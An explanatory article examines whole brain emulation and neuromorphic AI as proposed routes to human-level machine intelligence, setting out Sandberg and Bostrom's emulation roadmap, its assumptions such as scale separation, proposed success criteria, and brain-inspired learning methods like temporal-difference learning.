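# Whole brain emulation and neuromorphic AI as routes to human-level machine intelligence, and why claims about them are hard to test

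## The two routes and the claims made for them

Whole brain emulation and neuromorphic AI are two proposed ways of building a machine as capable as a person, and both start from the human brain. Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain into software in enough detail that the copy works like the original. Neuromorphic AI means building an AI system on some of the principles by which brains compute, without copying any one brain. Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's. Whether anybody has built neuromorphic AI depends largely on how strictly the term is defined.

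Both routes aim for human-level machine intelligence. In a 2014 article for The Conversation, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the phrase for a machine that equals or beats a "typical human" at "most human professions". This definition covers only what the machine can do, not how it works, whether it is conscious or whether it resembles any actual person.

### Bostrom's account

Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, thought that several paths should eventually lead to human-level machine intelligence and that nobody knew which would get there first. Two of them relied little on knowledge of the brain: working out intelligence mathematically from first principles, and searching for it with brute computing power.

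In the emulation procedure Bostrom described, engineers would freeze a brain or vitrify it (cool it into a glassy solid), cut it into thin slices and scan the slices with an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software would trace the connections between the nerve cells and build a three-dimensional map. Modellers would combine the map with mathematical descriptions of how each type of cell behaves, and a large enough computer would run the resulting model. Bostrom expected this to require very sophisticated technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough". A good enough copy would in principle keep the beliefs, desires and personality of the person whose brain was copied. He thought a cruder version, with a distorted, roughly human mind, would probably come earlier.

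His account of neuromorphic AI is looser. He thought a full understanding of the brain was a very long way off, but suspected that programmers could do without one. They already knew that the brain is a neural network, that it learns by reinforcement (from reward and punishment) and that it processes perception in a hierarchy of stages. He wrote that there might be "a few more basic principles" to discover, after which somebody could build an AI that borrowed from biology without trying to be fully realistic. He did not much like this prospect, because the builders could succeed without properly understanding what they had built.

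Emulation needs an enormous amount of data and machinery but supposedly little theory. Neuromorphic AI needs far less data, but it depends on theory that is still incomplete, and Bostrom could not say which pieces were missing or how many there were.

### Neurons, wiring and models of neurons

A neuron is a nerve cell that takes in signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends signals out along another fibre, the axon. The outgoing signal is usually a spike, an all-or-nothing electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond. A synapse is a junction where one neuron makes another more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with experience, which is how neuroscientists think brains store much of what they learn. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from the Oxford institute, estimate that a human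 brain has 10<sup>14</sup> or more synapses.

A connectome is a synapse-by-synapse map of the connections between neurons, though some authors also use the word for coarser maps of the links between brain regions. Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists about ten for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and several for the fruit fly. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain it reports is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with around 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses.

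A connectome is a wiring diagram, so simulating a brain from one also requires rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs. The simplest common model is the point neuron, which ignores the cell's shape. It adds up its inputs, fires when the total crosses a threshold, then resets. A multi-compartment model represents the shape by dividing the cell into small segments, each with its own voltage and membrane properties. The modeller calculates the currents between segments, so two inputs on one branch can have a different effect from the same two inputs on separate branches.

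The extra detail takes a lot of computation. Sandberg and Bostrom list a simulation of part of the cerebellum, run by Howell and colleagues in 2000, that used 4,500 compartments for each of 16 large Purkinje cells and a single compartment for each of 244,000 small granule cells. A supercomputer with 128 processors needed 4,500 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

### Emulation and simulation

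In computing, an emulator is a program that reproduces the low-level workings of another machine and so can run that machine's software. Sandberg and Bostrom applied the term to brains. They distinguished emulation, which matches a system's outputs by reproducing its internal causes at some chosen level of detail, from simulation, which need only match the outputs.

They gave the difference a formal version. Suppose a system has a state *x*, receives inputs *I* and produces outputs *O*, according to

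x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with its own state *X* and rules *F* and *G*, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of states. Taken literally, this is too strict for brains, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and a tiny initial error then grows until the two systems diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy would do something the original might well have done.

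Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. They argue that the model falls short because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it.

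A longer record may not help much. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a recording of everything a person senses and does over a lifetime would contain less than 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits. They compared this with the brain's 10<sup>14</sup> synaptic strengths, which are spread among 10<sup>22</sup> possible connections. If the wiring had no regularities, listing which connections exist would take nearly 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, more than ten times the size of the recording. Real wiring certainly has regularities, so the true gap is smaller, but nobody knows by how much. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that recordings could be used to rebuild a particular brain, but it doesn't prove that they couldn't.

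The model in the diary example fails at being the diarist, but that is no reason to think it would fail at accountancy. Human-level machine intelligence is a matter of doing jobs, so a mere simulation would qualify if it did them well enough. Emulation is attractive because anyone who copied the right causes would also get the abilities, without first having to work out what those abilities consist of.

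How much of a brain a model must copy to count as an emulation is partly a matter of convention. Zanichelli and colleagues set a demanding minimum that includes a complete and verified connectome, multi-compartment neurons, connections that grow and disappear, and interacting neuromodulators (chemicals that change how neurons respond to their other inputs). A model made of point neurons does not meet this minimum, however well its outputs match the brain's, whereas the experts Sandberg and Bostrom consulted allowed for simpler cells. Zanichelli and colleagues also reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the animal's neurons. In their scheme, a model that meets the minimum is a candidate, and its accuracy still needs a separate test.

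### Neuromorphic AI and neuromorphic hardware

The word "neuromorphic" comes from chip design, which causes much confusion. Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, used it in his 1990 paper *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* for electronic systems built on the organizing principles of the nervous system. He was concerned with energy efficiency. He estimated that the brain was a billion times more efficient than the digital technology of 1990, and ten million times more efficient than the best digital technology he could imagine. He argued that much of the waste came from switching about 10,000 transistors to perform one operation, when the physics of a few transistors could do comparable work directly.

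His main example was a silicon retina designed by Misha Mahowald. The chip has light sensors in a hexagonal grid, with resistors joining each point to its six neighbours. Voltage spreads through the resistors and fades with distance, so the voltage at each point settles at an average of the light nearby. The circuit's currents compute this average without a program. The output is the difference between the local sensor's signal and that average, which sharpens edges and lets the chip handle a huge range of brightness.

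Neuromorphic hardware consists of chips whose circuits work somewhat like neurons and synapses, whatever software they run. *How we created neuromorphic engineering* (Mead, 2020) still described the field's aim as computing hardware that mimics nervous systems. Bostrom's neuromorphic AI is a claim about design principles, and a program that embodied them could run on ordinary processors. A chip full of silicon neurons could also run a program that isn't intelligent. An efficient chip might make either route cheaper, but its efficiency isn't evidence that anyone has found the right principles.

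Bostrom's own term is also imprecise. The features he counted as already known, including neural networks and reinforcement learning, are standard in AI systems whose designers don't claim to imitate the brain. He did not specify how much a system must borrow from biology, or how recently, to qualify.

### Where the proposals came from

J. D. Bernal imagined replacing brains with machinery in 1929, long before anybody had a plan for it. The roboticist Hans Moravec brought the idea to a wide audience in the late 1980s with *Mind Children*, in which software takes over a conscious brain neuron by neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom regard Ralph Merkle's report for Xerox, *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989), as the first careful analysis. At the time, researchers traced neurons largely by eye, in reconstructions of at most a few hundred cells, and nobody had fully automated the job for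 nervous tissue. Merkle concluded from the falling cost of computing and progress in microscopy that a complete analysis of the human brain's cellular connections was "only a few decades away". No mammal had a complete connectome by 2025, but "a few decades" is too vague for this to clearly refute his prediction.

Merkle's report in effect covered both routes. He also pointed out that neuroscience had already inspired neural networks, and he thought a deep understanding of natural brains might come to dominate AI design.

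The 2008 Oxford report grew out of a May 2007 workshop at which the Future of Humanity Institute brought together specialists in neuroscience, scanning, computing and nanotechnology. Sandberg and Bostrom called it a roadmap and a first draft. They divided the work into three steps, which were scanning a brain, translating the images into a model and running the model. They also warned that a technology that exists only in theory invites untestable claims. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, presented emulation, alongside AI, as a possible path to machines that far exceed human ability. Katja Grace (2014) summarised the relevant chapter for an online discussion in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*. In her summary, the technologies for all three steps looked attainable by very roughly mid-century, and an AI that copied only a few insights from the brain might be very unlike a human. In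 the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that lessons from the brain would speed up AI before emulation arrived. He allowed that emulation could still come as a sudden jump if imaging and computing power ran far ahead of neuroscience.

### Four kinds of claim

Claims about the two routes are of at least four kinds, which are easy to confuse. A feasibility claim is that people can carry out a route. A sufficiency claim is that the stated ingredients are enough to produce human-level machine intelligence. An order claim is that one route will succeed before another, and a date claim is about when a route will succeed.

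| Claim | Whole brain emulation | Neuromorphic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Sandberg and Bostrom: extrapolations of current technology could, it seems, achieve it | Bostrom in The Conversation: people might extract the brain's basic principles without fully understanding the brain |
| Sufficiency | Bostrom: a scan, models of the neuron types and a big enough computer will do, with no deep new theory | Bostrom: the known principles will do, with perhaps a few more |
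| Order | Christiano, under Grace's summary: emulation could come first if imaging and computing outrun neuroscience | Merkle in *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures*: studying brains might be faster than rediscovering intelligence from scratch |
| Date | Grace, summarising Bostrom: the technologies look attainable by very roughly mid-century | Bostrom gives no separate date |

A small success can support a feasibility claim. If somebody produced a working emulation from a scan of a fly's brain, that would show the method works at that size, and the next question would be whether it scales. Testing a sufficiency claim requires a stricter experiment, in which somebody builds the system from only the listed ingredients. Sufficiency also doesn't imply feasibility, since a perfect scan might be all that an emulation requires and still be impossible to make.

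Claims about which route will arrive first compare rates of progress, so evidence about one route cannot settle them. A complete mouse connectome would bring emulation closer, but it would not show whether AI built without brain data had advanced further in the same years. The choice of rival also matters, because brain-inspired AI could easily arrive before one rival and after another. Merkle compared it with AI built from scratch, while Bostrom, in expecting emulation research to spill over into neuromorphic AI, compared it with emulation.

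Neuromorphic AI hardly has a predicted date, even though dates look like the simplest claims to check, since one only has to wait. The survey Bostrom cited, which gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2050, covered machines of every kind. One cannot derive a date of before about 2050 for neuromorphic AI by combining the mid-century estimate for emulation with his expectation of a spillover. Bostrom thought that emulation research would probably contribute to neuromorphic AI early on, but an AI system can benefit from brain research for decades without reaching human level.

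## The theoretical case for emulating a brain

The case for whole brain emulation starts from the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) can compute anything that a physical process can compute. If brain activity is a computation of this kind, some program could in principle carry it out. Sandberg and Bostrom based their 2008 argument on this thesis, but they pointed out that it doesn't make the program practical to run. The thesis also doesn't show how to write the program.

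Whole brain emulation aims to copy what the brain already does. This would require a database of the brain's parts at some level of detail, and local update rules that give each part's next state from its present state and the signals that reach it. The modellers would not have to know why a patch of cortex has the layout it has, or what it contributes to thinking. For example, the brain may combine the features of an object into one concept through synchronised oscillations. If the oscillations result from the properties of neurons and their connections, a correct model of the neurons and connections will oscillate too, even if the modellers have never heard of the theory.

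Emulation still needs some theory. Modellers must know enough to tell relevant data from irrelevant data, and enough about sleep, memory or behaviour to notice when a model has gone wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that researchers on a successful project would have a broad understanding of the brain's low-level machinery but might have very little idea how it produces intelligence.

### Scanning, translation and simulation

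A scanner has to resolve the finest structures that carry signals. The thinnest axons, and the narrow necks that attach many synapses to their dendrites, can be 50 nanometres across or less. The participants in the 2007 Oxford workshop therefore thought a scan would need a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. At the time, only electron microscopy seemed able to trace synaptic connections, but it shows little of a cell's chemistry.

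A scan of preserved tissue also misses anything the brain held only as ongoing activity, so the emulation would probably wake with amnesia for the period just before the scan. Sandberg and Bostrom didn't think it would lose more than that. People have recovered from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity temporarily stopped, and they were still the same people afterwards.

Translation turns the images into a model. The software has to trace the connections, sort the neurons into types, and estimate numbers such as the strength of each synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom considered estimating these numbers the hardest and least understood part of the problem. Some functions are visible in the anatomy. Synapses with a thick layer of material on the receiving side mostly excite the next neuron, while those with a thin layer appear to inhibit it. But "silent" synapses, which lack a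 particular receptor in their membrane, look just like active ones under an electron microscope, so detecting them would take an extra chemical method.

The argument depends on dead tissue revealing enough to set the model's parameters. Sandberg and Bostrom list this among their main uncertainties but leave it out of their formal list of assumptions, where it seems to belong. Even a perfect image of a brain and a perfect theory of neurons would not be enough to build an emulation if the image did not show which parameters to use. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still described inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem.

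The final step is to run the brain model with a simulated body and environment. The brain model sends motor signals to the body model, which converts them into movement. The environment model computes the effects of that movement, and the body model converts these into sensory signals for the brain model. A robot could replace the simulated body.

### What the argument assumes

Sandberg and Bostrom listed their assumptions openly, and the failure of some would do much more damage than the failure of others.

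Brain-centredness is the assumption that accurate behaviour requires a model of the brain and some parts of the body, but not of the whole body. If it is false, emulation becomes a larger project of the same kind. Simulation tractability means that a computer people can actually build could run the model. If that is false, emulation might remain possible in principle, but a completed scan would sit in storage. (A model that ran slowly would still be an emulation, though it could not hold a conversation at normal speed.)

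Component tractability is the assumption that scientists can understand the smallest modelled parts well enough to simulate them accurately. If they can't, a project could complete its database and still have no correct rules to apply to it. Non-organicism is the assumption that understanding the parts and their interactions is enough, without a total understanding of the brain. If this is false, emulation loses most of its appeal as a route to machine intelligence, because its builders would need the theory they had hoped to avoid, and they could probably use that theory to write an AI directly.

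Computability is the assumption that a Turing machine can compute brain activity, or at least every aspect of it that affects behaviour. If this assumption is false, no digital computer can emulate a brain, however fast it is, although some other kind of machine might.

The remaining assumption is scale separation, and the whole plan depends on it.

### Scale separation

Nobody can track every molecule in a brain, so modellers need a level of detail at which they can stop. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that at least one such level exists. A complete and accurate database of the brain at that level would be enough to reproduce its behaviour, and modellers could replace everything smaller with a summary of its effects.

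They illustrated the idea with a laser, in which huge numbers of atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field. On the large scale, patterns of light called modes grow or decay. The modes and the atomic events differ so much in scale that a physicist can simulate the modes accurately without following the atoms. Fluid turbulence lacks this separation. Swirls of many sizes affect one another, with no gap in the range of sizes where a modeller could safely stop, so predicting the large-scale flow requires simulating the small-scale flow as well.

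Computers have scale separation because engineers designed them that way. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 5*, from a workshop series on revising the 2008 report, gives the example of a program that runs Nintendo games on a PC. The program must reproduce the console's operations on bits, but the original circuits and the quality of their silicon don't matter.

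In *Your mind will not be uploaded*, the physicist Richard Jones objected that we should expect such a clean separation of levels only in things that somebody designed, since evolution had no reason to separate the brain's levels to make modelling easier. In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, a response to a book review by Jones, the economist Robin Hanson said that brain scientists do find familiar design principles in brains, even though brains evolved. This is partly an appeal to authority. A better reply is that many things nobody designed also have separate scales. Astronomers can predict a planet's orbit without knowing what is on its surface, and physicists can calculate how heat spreads through a metal bar without locating its molecules. These examples show that Jones's objection fails as a general rule, but not that brains also have a level that can be modelled without the details below it.

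The evidence on how much biological detail an emulation needs is mixed. Sandberg and Bostrom cited an experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which stimulating a single neuron could influence an animal's sensory decision, so a very small disturbance can sometimes grow into a difference in behaviour. But Eugene Izhikevich found a model neuron with two variables that leaves out the biophysics and still reproduces the firing patterns of much more detailed models, with about a hundredth of the computation. Whether a brain made of such neurons would work depends on whether the missing biophysics affects anything else, such as the exact timing of spikes across a network.

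EBRAINS's *Multiscale simulations successfully connect micro- and macro levels of brain activity* describes a more recent result that covers a wider range of scales. Researchers at Paris-Saclay University linked models of single neurons, networks, averaged populations and the whole brain, then used the combined model to predict how an anaesthetic's action on synaptic receptors changes activity across the brain. This is encouraging because population averages were enough to link the two levels without a model of every cell. But averages work best when a cause acts on vast numbers of receptors in much the same way, as an anaesthetic does. A memory presumably depends on differences between neighbouring synapses, which averaging removes.

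Sandberg and Bostrom suggested several places where a usable boundary might lie. A simple model of what a synapse does to signals might replace its detailed chemistry, or concentrations might replace individual molecules. A less likely possibility is that an emulation needs to track only the activity of minicolumns, which are vertical groups of about 100 connected neurons. As a last resort, one could simulate the atoms.

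They also said that emulation would be infeasible if no such level exists. A model at any one scale would then always miss influences from smaller scales. It might still be useful for studying a particular phenomenon, but it would not reproduce the causes of the brain's behaviour. This condition is hard to test because atoms count as a level, so after any failed emulation a supporter can say that the model was too coarse and propose a finer one. For practical purposes, emulation is infeasible if the brain has no level that people can both scan and simulate, and it is considerably easier to find evidence for that.

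### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a list of levels from John Fiala, a workshop participant. From level 5 downwards, each level keeps the details of the one before and adds more.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Regions as working units, and the links between them |
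| 3 | Analog network population model | Time-averaged activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Spikes and changing synaptic states |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in parts of each cell |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together |
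| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where the complexes are inside the cell |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The positions of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

Models lower in the table require less understanding of the brain but more computing power. At the bottom, the mechanics of molecules is well understood, but a brain contains an enormous number of them. At the top, a model could be small, but researchers would have to work out what each brain region computes, which is close to the understanding that emulation was meant to avoid needing.

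In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus seemed to be that emulation would need a model somewhere between levels 4 and 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two others thought early emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9 until researchers learned what they could leave out. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing an individual, and that a full account of what neurons compute would probably take level 6 or deeper. The report thanks thirteen participants by name. The poll is a useful record of what they guessed, but it is weak evidence about how detailed an emulation must be, because people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are unlikely to be its harshest critics.

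The biology of neurons gives better reasons to look in this range. Some synapses grow stronger or weaker depending on which of two neurons fires first, with a precision of under 5 milliseconds. Level 3 would lose that order because it averages activity over time. Branches of a single neuron can also combine their inputs in ways that a model treating the neuron as a single point can't reproduce, which favours level 5. Chemistry may require going deeper, since researchers had identified about 200 chemical species with a role in changing synaptic strength. But many of these may be backups for a few basic functions, in which case a simpler rule could replace most of them.

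Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the field seventeen years later and still called the choice of necessary details an unresolved, empirical question.

### What would count as success

Sandberg and Bostrom ranked success criteria for brain emulation from lowest to highest. The lowest three are a parts list (1a), a complete scan (1b) and a database that combines them (2), none of which is an emulation. The next three are a functional brain emulation (3), a species-generic emulation (4) and an individual emulation (5). The highest three are an emulation that can fill a particular social role, such as a job (6a), one with conscious experiences like the original's (6b), and one that is a continuation of the original person (6c). Sandberg and Bostrom mainly examined criteria 1 to 5 because they considered the highest three poorly understood and hard to turn into tests.

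Criteria 3, 4 and 5 require different observations, as an imaginary mouse emulation shows. For criterion 3, the model must produce a substantial range of a mouse brain's basic activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep and the patterns of waking. A researcher could check this using only recordings of other mice. For criterion 4, the emulation must show the full range of mouse behaviour and be able to learn whatever a mouse can learn, which a model could fail to do even if it produced perfect sleep waves. Testing this requires giving the emulation a body and an environment and observing it for a long time.

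Criterion 5 requires the emulation to resemble the scanned mouse more than any other mouse, so the researcher needs to know something particular to that mouse. One could train it to run a maze before the scan, then test whether its emulation can follow the route without further training. An emulation of an untrained mouse should fail, and so should a generic model built from average mouse data, although the generic model might easily pass criterion 4.

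An emulation might also meet a higher criterion on the ladder while failing a lower one. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that an emulation whose synapses could not change would be like a severely confused person who cannot form new memories. A mouse emulated this way might still remember the old maze. It would fail criterion 4 but still be recognisably one particular mouse, so it could have a fair claim to criterion 5.

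The criterion an emulation must meet depends on its purpose. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum begins *Everything and More* with three hopes people have for emulation: human-level AI, superintelligence and immortality. Immortality needs criterion 6c, but criterion 4 would probably be enough for human-level machine intelligence. An emulation with the full human capacity to learn could presumably train for most professions, even if it resembled nobody in particular. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, likewise look to tests of function to decide which details an emulation should keep.

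### From worm to human

The proposed programme has two phases. In the first, researchers develop the methods on small samples and settle the basic scientific questions, including what level of detail an emulation needs. They need test cases with known answers to check scans and models against. They also need to show that they can infer function from a scan, and to build a body simulation, ideally one that could "fool" a real animal connected to it. The second phase starts once a largely automated pipeline can turn a piece of tissue into a working model. The main task is then to scale up the pipeline.

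Sandberg and Bostrom suggested starting with part of a nervous system, such as the retina, which is easy to reach and fairly well understood. The first whole animal would probably be *C. elegans* or another species in which every individual has the same set of neurons. Next would come a snail or an insect, which researchers could train beforehand to check whether learned responses survive the scan. Mice or rats would test the method on mammalian anatomy. Larger mammals would give more information about safety and about how well memory, skill and individuality survive, before anyone tried the method on a human.

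Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished these emulations from an organism simulation, which combines a nervous system, a body and an environment using typical data for the species. A simulated worm may crawl convincingly without being a copy of any particular worm. *C. elegans* already had a complete wiring diagram in 2008, but its neurons are so small that researchers had trouble recording from them, and detailed measurements of their electrical behaviour were still missing. Sandberg and Bostrom nevertheless saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation immediately, and later work on worms, fish and flies has tested that judgement.

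The pace of the later steps depends on which technology matures last. If it is computing power, emulations of larger and larger animals would appear one after another, and people would see a human emulation coming. If it is scanning resolution or neuron models, computers could already be powerful enough to emulate a human brain when that technology is ready, and the progression from simple to complex animals might then be very quick.

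### Chaos

The brain very plausibly contains chaotic dynamics, and no scan is perfect, so an emulation would soon behave differently from the original brain. Sandberg and Bostrom answered this objection with their softer standard, which requires only that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise.

Synapses are unreliable and heat makes molecules move randomly, so even if the same brain could be started twice from the same state, the two runs would diverge. Meaningful brain states survive despite this noise. A tester would therefore have to compare ranges of behaviour, because a mismatch between two single runs could result from noise alone.

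This is a good reply for errors that behave like noise, but wrong parameters often don't. If a neuron adds up 10,000 inputs, each with independent random noise of typical size *s*, much of the noise cancels, and the total varies by about √10,000 × *s*, or 100*s*. If the model makes every input too strong by only 0.01*s*, the errors are all in the same direction, so they add up to 10,000 × 0.01*s*, which is also 100*s*. An error at each synapse that is only one per cent of the noise there therefore adds up to an error as large as the noise in the neuron's total input. Chaos doesn't rule out emulation, but errors must meet a stricter standard than "below the noise" suggests, in circuits as well as in their parts.

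### Unknown chemicals and glial cells

Another objection is that researchers can't copy parts of the brain they haven't discovered. By 2008 they knew of about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, and the number was still rising. Sandberg and Bostrom replied that the genome limits how many remain undiscovered. Humans have about 800 genes for one large family of receptors, and about half of those receptors serve the senses. In 2003, about 150 to 200 of the rest had not been matched to a chemical. At seven or eight matches a year, researchers would finish in about 20 years and find around 50 more transmitters. Unexpected signals could still exist outside this family. In *C. elegans*, for instance, researchers had recently found that protons act as a signal in the defecation rhythm.

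In their summary table, Sandberg and Bostrom rated undiscovered transmitters and modulators as very likely to matter but only a minor problem to implement. That seems optimistic. Adding another variable to a program is easy, but elsewhere in their report they called measuring and modelling all the interactions "a sizeable challenge". According to Zanichelli and colleagues, most models in 2025 still left neuromodulation out.

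Glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, can excite or inhibit nearby neurons, though scientists long thought they only provided support. Waves of calcium also spread through networks of them. Including glia in fine detail would raise an emulation's storage needs at least tenfold. The increase in computation would be smaller, because calcium in glia changes over seconds while spikes take milliseconds. On this account, neither glia nor new transmitters would make emulation impossible, but a scan would have to detect them too, and an emulation that lacked them could fail without anyone knowing why.

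### The body

Brains develop and work inside bodies, so a brain model on its own may not do much. Sandberg and Bostrom agreed that an emulation would need some kind of body, and noted that people deprived of sensation or movement show mental deficits within days. They distinguished an adequate body, which gives the brain model enough of the right signals to function, from a convincing one, which feels like the original. Only an adequate body is needed at first. A model of human movement with 200 rigid bones already ran on an ordinary workstation.

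The spinal cord is a harder case because its circuits learn, so an emulation of the brain alone would lose some of the body control the original had learned. A generic spinal cord might adapt to its new brain, but perhaps only after months of something like rehabilitation, during which the simulated body would be more or less paralysed. Scanning the cord too would be simpler and would add almost no work, because the cord has about 13.5 million neurons, roughly one for every ten thousand in the brain.

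The body also supplies the brain with hormones, nutrients and other chemicals. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that human metabolism involves 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, most of which change over a second or longer. They judged that modelling these would be manageable compared with modelling the brain. Their replies make it plausible that brain-centredness is nearly true, and where it fails, the remedy is usually to model a bit more of the body.

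### Computability and consciousness

Some doubters say a digital computer can't copy a brain because the brain is analogue, meaning its voltages and concentrations vary continuously. In theory, a machine that could use continuous quantities with unlimited precision might compute things that no Turing machine can. Sandberg and Bostrom replied that noise makes such precision useless in a brain. A 16-bit number divides a range of 100 millivolts, roughly the height of a spike, into steps of about 1.5 microvolts, much smaller than the background noise in recordings of brain tissue, which is tens of microvolts. They admitted that computation beyond a Turing machine might be hard to detect. Repeated failures of emulation that nobody could otherwise explain would be some evidence for it, and a clear example of a mental ability that no Turing machine could match would be much stronger evidence.

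The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff have proposed that the brain relies on quantum effects. Sandberg and Bostrom cited estimates that the relevant quantum states would break down in 10<sup>-13</sup> seconds or less, about ten orders of magnitude too fast to influence neural activity. Defenders reply that something may protect the states for longer. If they are right, emulation would require a quantum computer and a new way to scan the brain. True randomness is less of a problem, because a good random number generator should imitate the brain's noise well enough.

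Other objections concern consciousness. *Is the mind a program?* requires the "software of the brain" to be simple enough for an ordinary computer on Earth to run, independent of lower-level details, and able to capture everything about conscious experience. The first two conditions are close to simulation tractability and scale separation. The third is an additional demand, and a simulation detailed enough to reproduce behaviour might not meet it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted in *only what is alive can be conscious*, doubts that brains divide sharply into "mindware" and "wetware".

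Sandberg and Bostrom thought that emulation up to criterion 6a needed no strong metaphysical assumptions. Criterion 6b does need one, which is that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials. Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* similarly distinguishes intelligence, which is about doing things, from consciousness, which is mostly about being. Seth's point would cast doubt on emulating either if the lack of a sharp division also meant that no model above the molecular level could behave like a brain. If his point is only about experience, an emulation could feel nothing and still do most human jobs.

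## The theoretical case for neuromorphic AI

Supporters of neuromorphic AI suspect that much of the brain's intelligence comes from a fairly small number of methods, which engineers could learn and reuse.

*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) described the task as a search through a vast number of possible designs, probably very few of which lead to human-level intelligence. The brain is the only existing proof that any design does, so studying it should narrow the search. Neuroscientists might discover a method that nobody in AI had thought of. They might also find that the brain relies on a method engineers already have but can't get to work well, which would be a reason to persist with it. But evolution had to build with slow, noisy cells, and a method that suits them may be a poor choice for a computer. Grace noted in *Superintelligence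 Reading Group 3* that evolution's success shows human-level intelligence is possible, but it is unclear how much it shows about the effort required.

Hassabis and colleagues, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, wanted to draw on the brain's goals and procedures. They considered its physical mechanism less relevant, so they did not ask engineers to be faithful to biology. They relied on the neuroscientist David Marr's view that one should understand a biological system at three levels: its goal, the procedure by which it reaches the goal, and the physical mechanism that carries out the procedure. The same procedure can run on different mechanisms. For example, a pocket calculator and a mechanical adding machine can both add by carrying digits, although one uses transistors and the other uses gears.

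Temporal-difference learning, one of their examples, shows how such a borrowing can work. Researchers developed it alongside experiments on animal conditioning. Suppose a dog learns that a light means food, and then hears a bell before the light on occasions when no food follows. The dog comes to respond to the bell too, although the bell has never led to food. A learner that waited for an actual reward before changing its predictions could not do this. A temporal-difference learner keeps a value *V* for each situation, and at every step it computes

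δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where *r* is any reward just received and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts the future. If the light is worth 1, the bell is worth 0 and γ is 0.9, moving from the bell to the light gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The learner raises the bell's value by some fraction of this without any food arriving. Programmers later used the method in expert-level backgammon and Go programs, and neuroscientists found that some dopamine neurons produce signals very like δ. Nobody had to copy a neuron.

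### Simple rules and complicated wiring

The brain's learning rules may be far simpler than the wiring they produce. A human genome has about three billion base pairs, each with four possible values, so it can hold at most about 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits. Even one bit for each of the brain's 10<sup>14</sup> or more synapses would take more than 15,000 times that capacity, so the genome can't contain a list of an adult's connections. Growth and learning must fill in most of the detail. But 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits is about 750 megabytes, enough to specify a great many separate mechanisms, so the learning rules could still be complex.

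In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, part of a series on the safety of brain-like AI, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. A brain region learns from scratch if its outputs are at first no more useful to the animal than chance, and become useful only through learning during the animal's life. He includes the cortex and striatum, which make up about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum, which makes up about 10%. The main exceptions are the hypothalamus and brainstem, which are useful from birth.

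Byrnes thinks the genes give these learning regions a rule for changing connections, a rule for producing outputs, a large-scale wiring plan and settings such as learning speed. If he is right, an AI builder needs those ingredients and can let the machine learn the rest from experience. An emulation project also has to copy everything the person has learned. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes calls understanding the brain well enough to build something like it "a dramatically easier task" than understanding the brain. He compares the easier task to knowing how to train an image-recognition network, which engineers can do without being able to explain what most of its units do.

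Some of the evidence comes from newborns. If the cortex is useless at birth, other regions must produce any useful behaviour a newborn has. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who claim that the cortex has no control over eye, face, head and limb movements at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. He admits that such evidence is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, since flashing lights and bursts of music also make them stick out their tongues. Behaviour seen at three months may also be learned, since an infant has been awake for about four million seconds by then.

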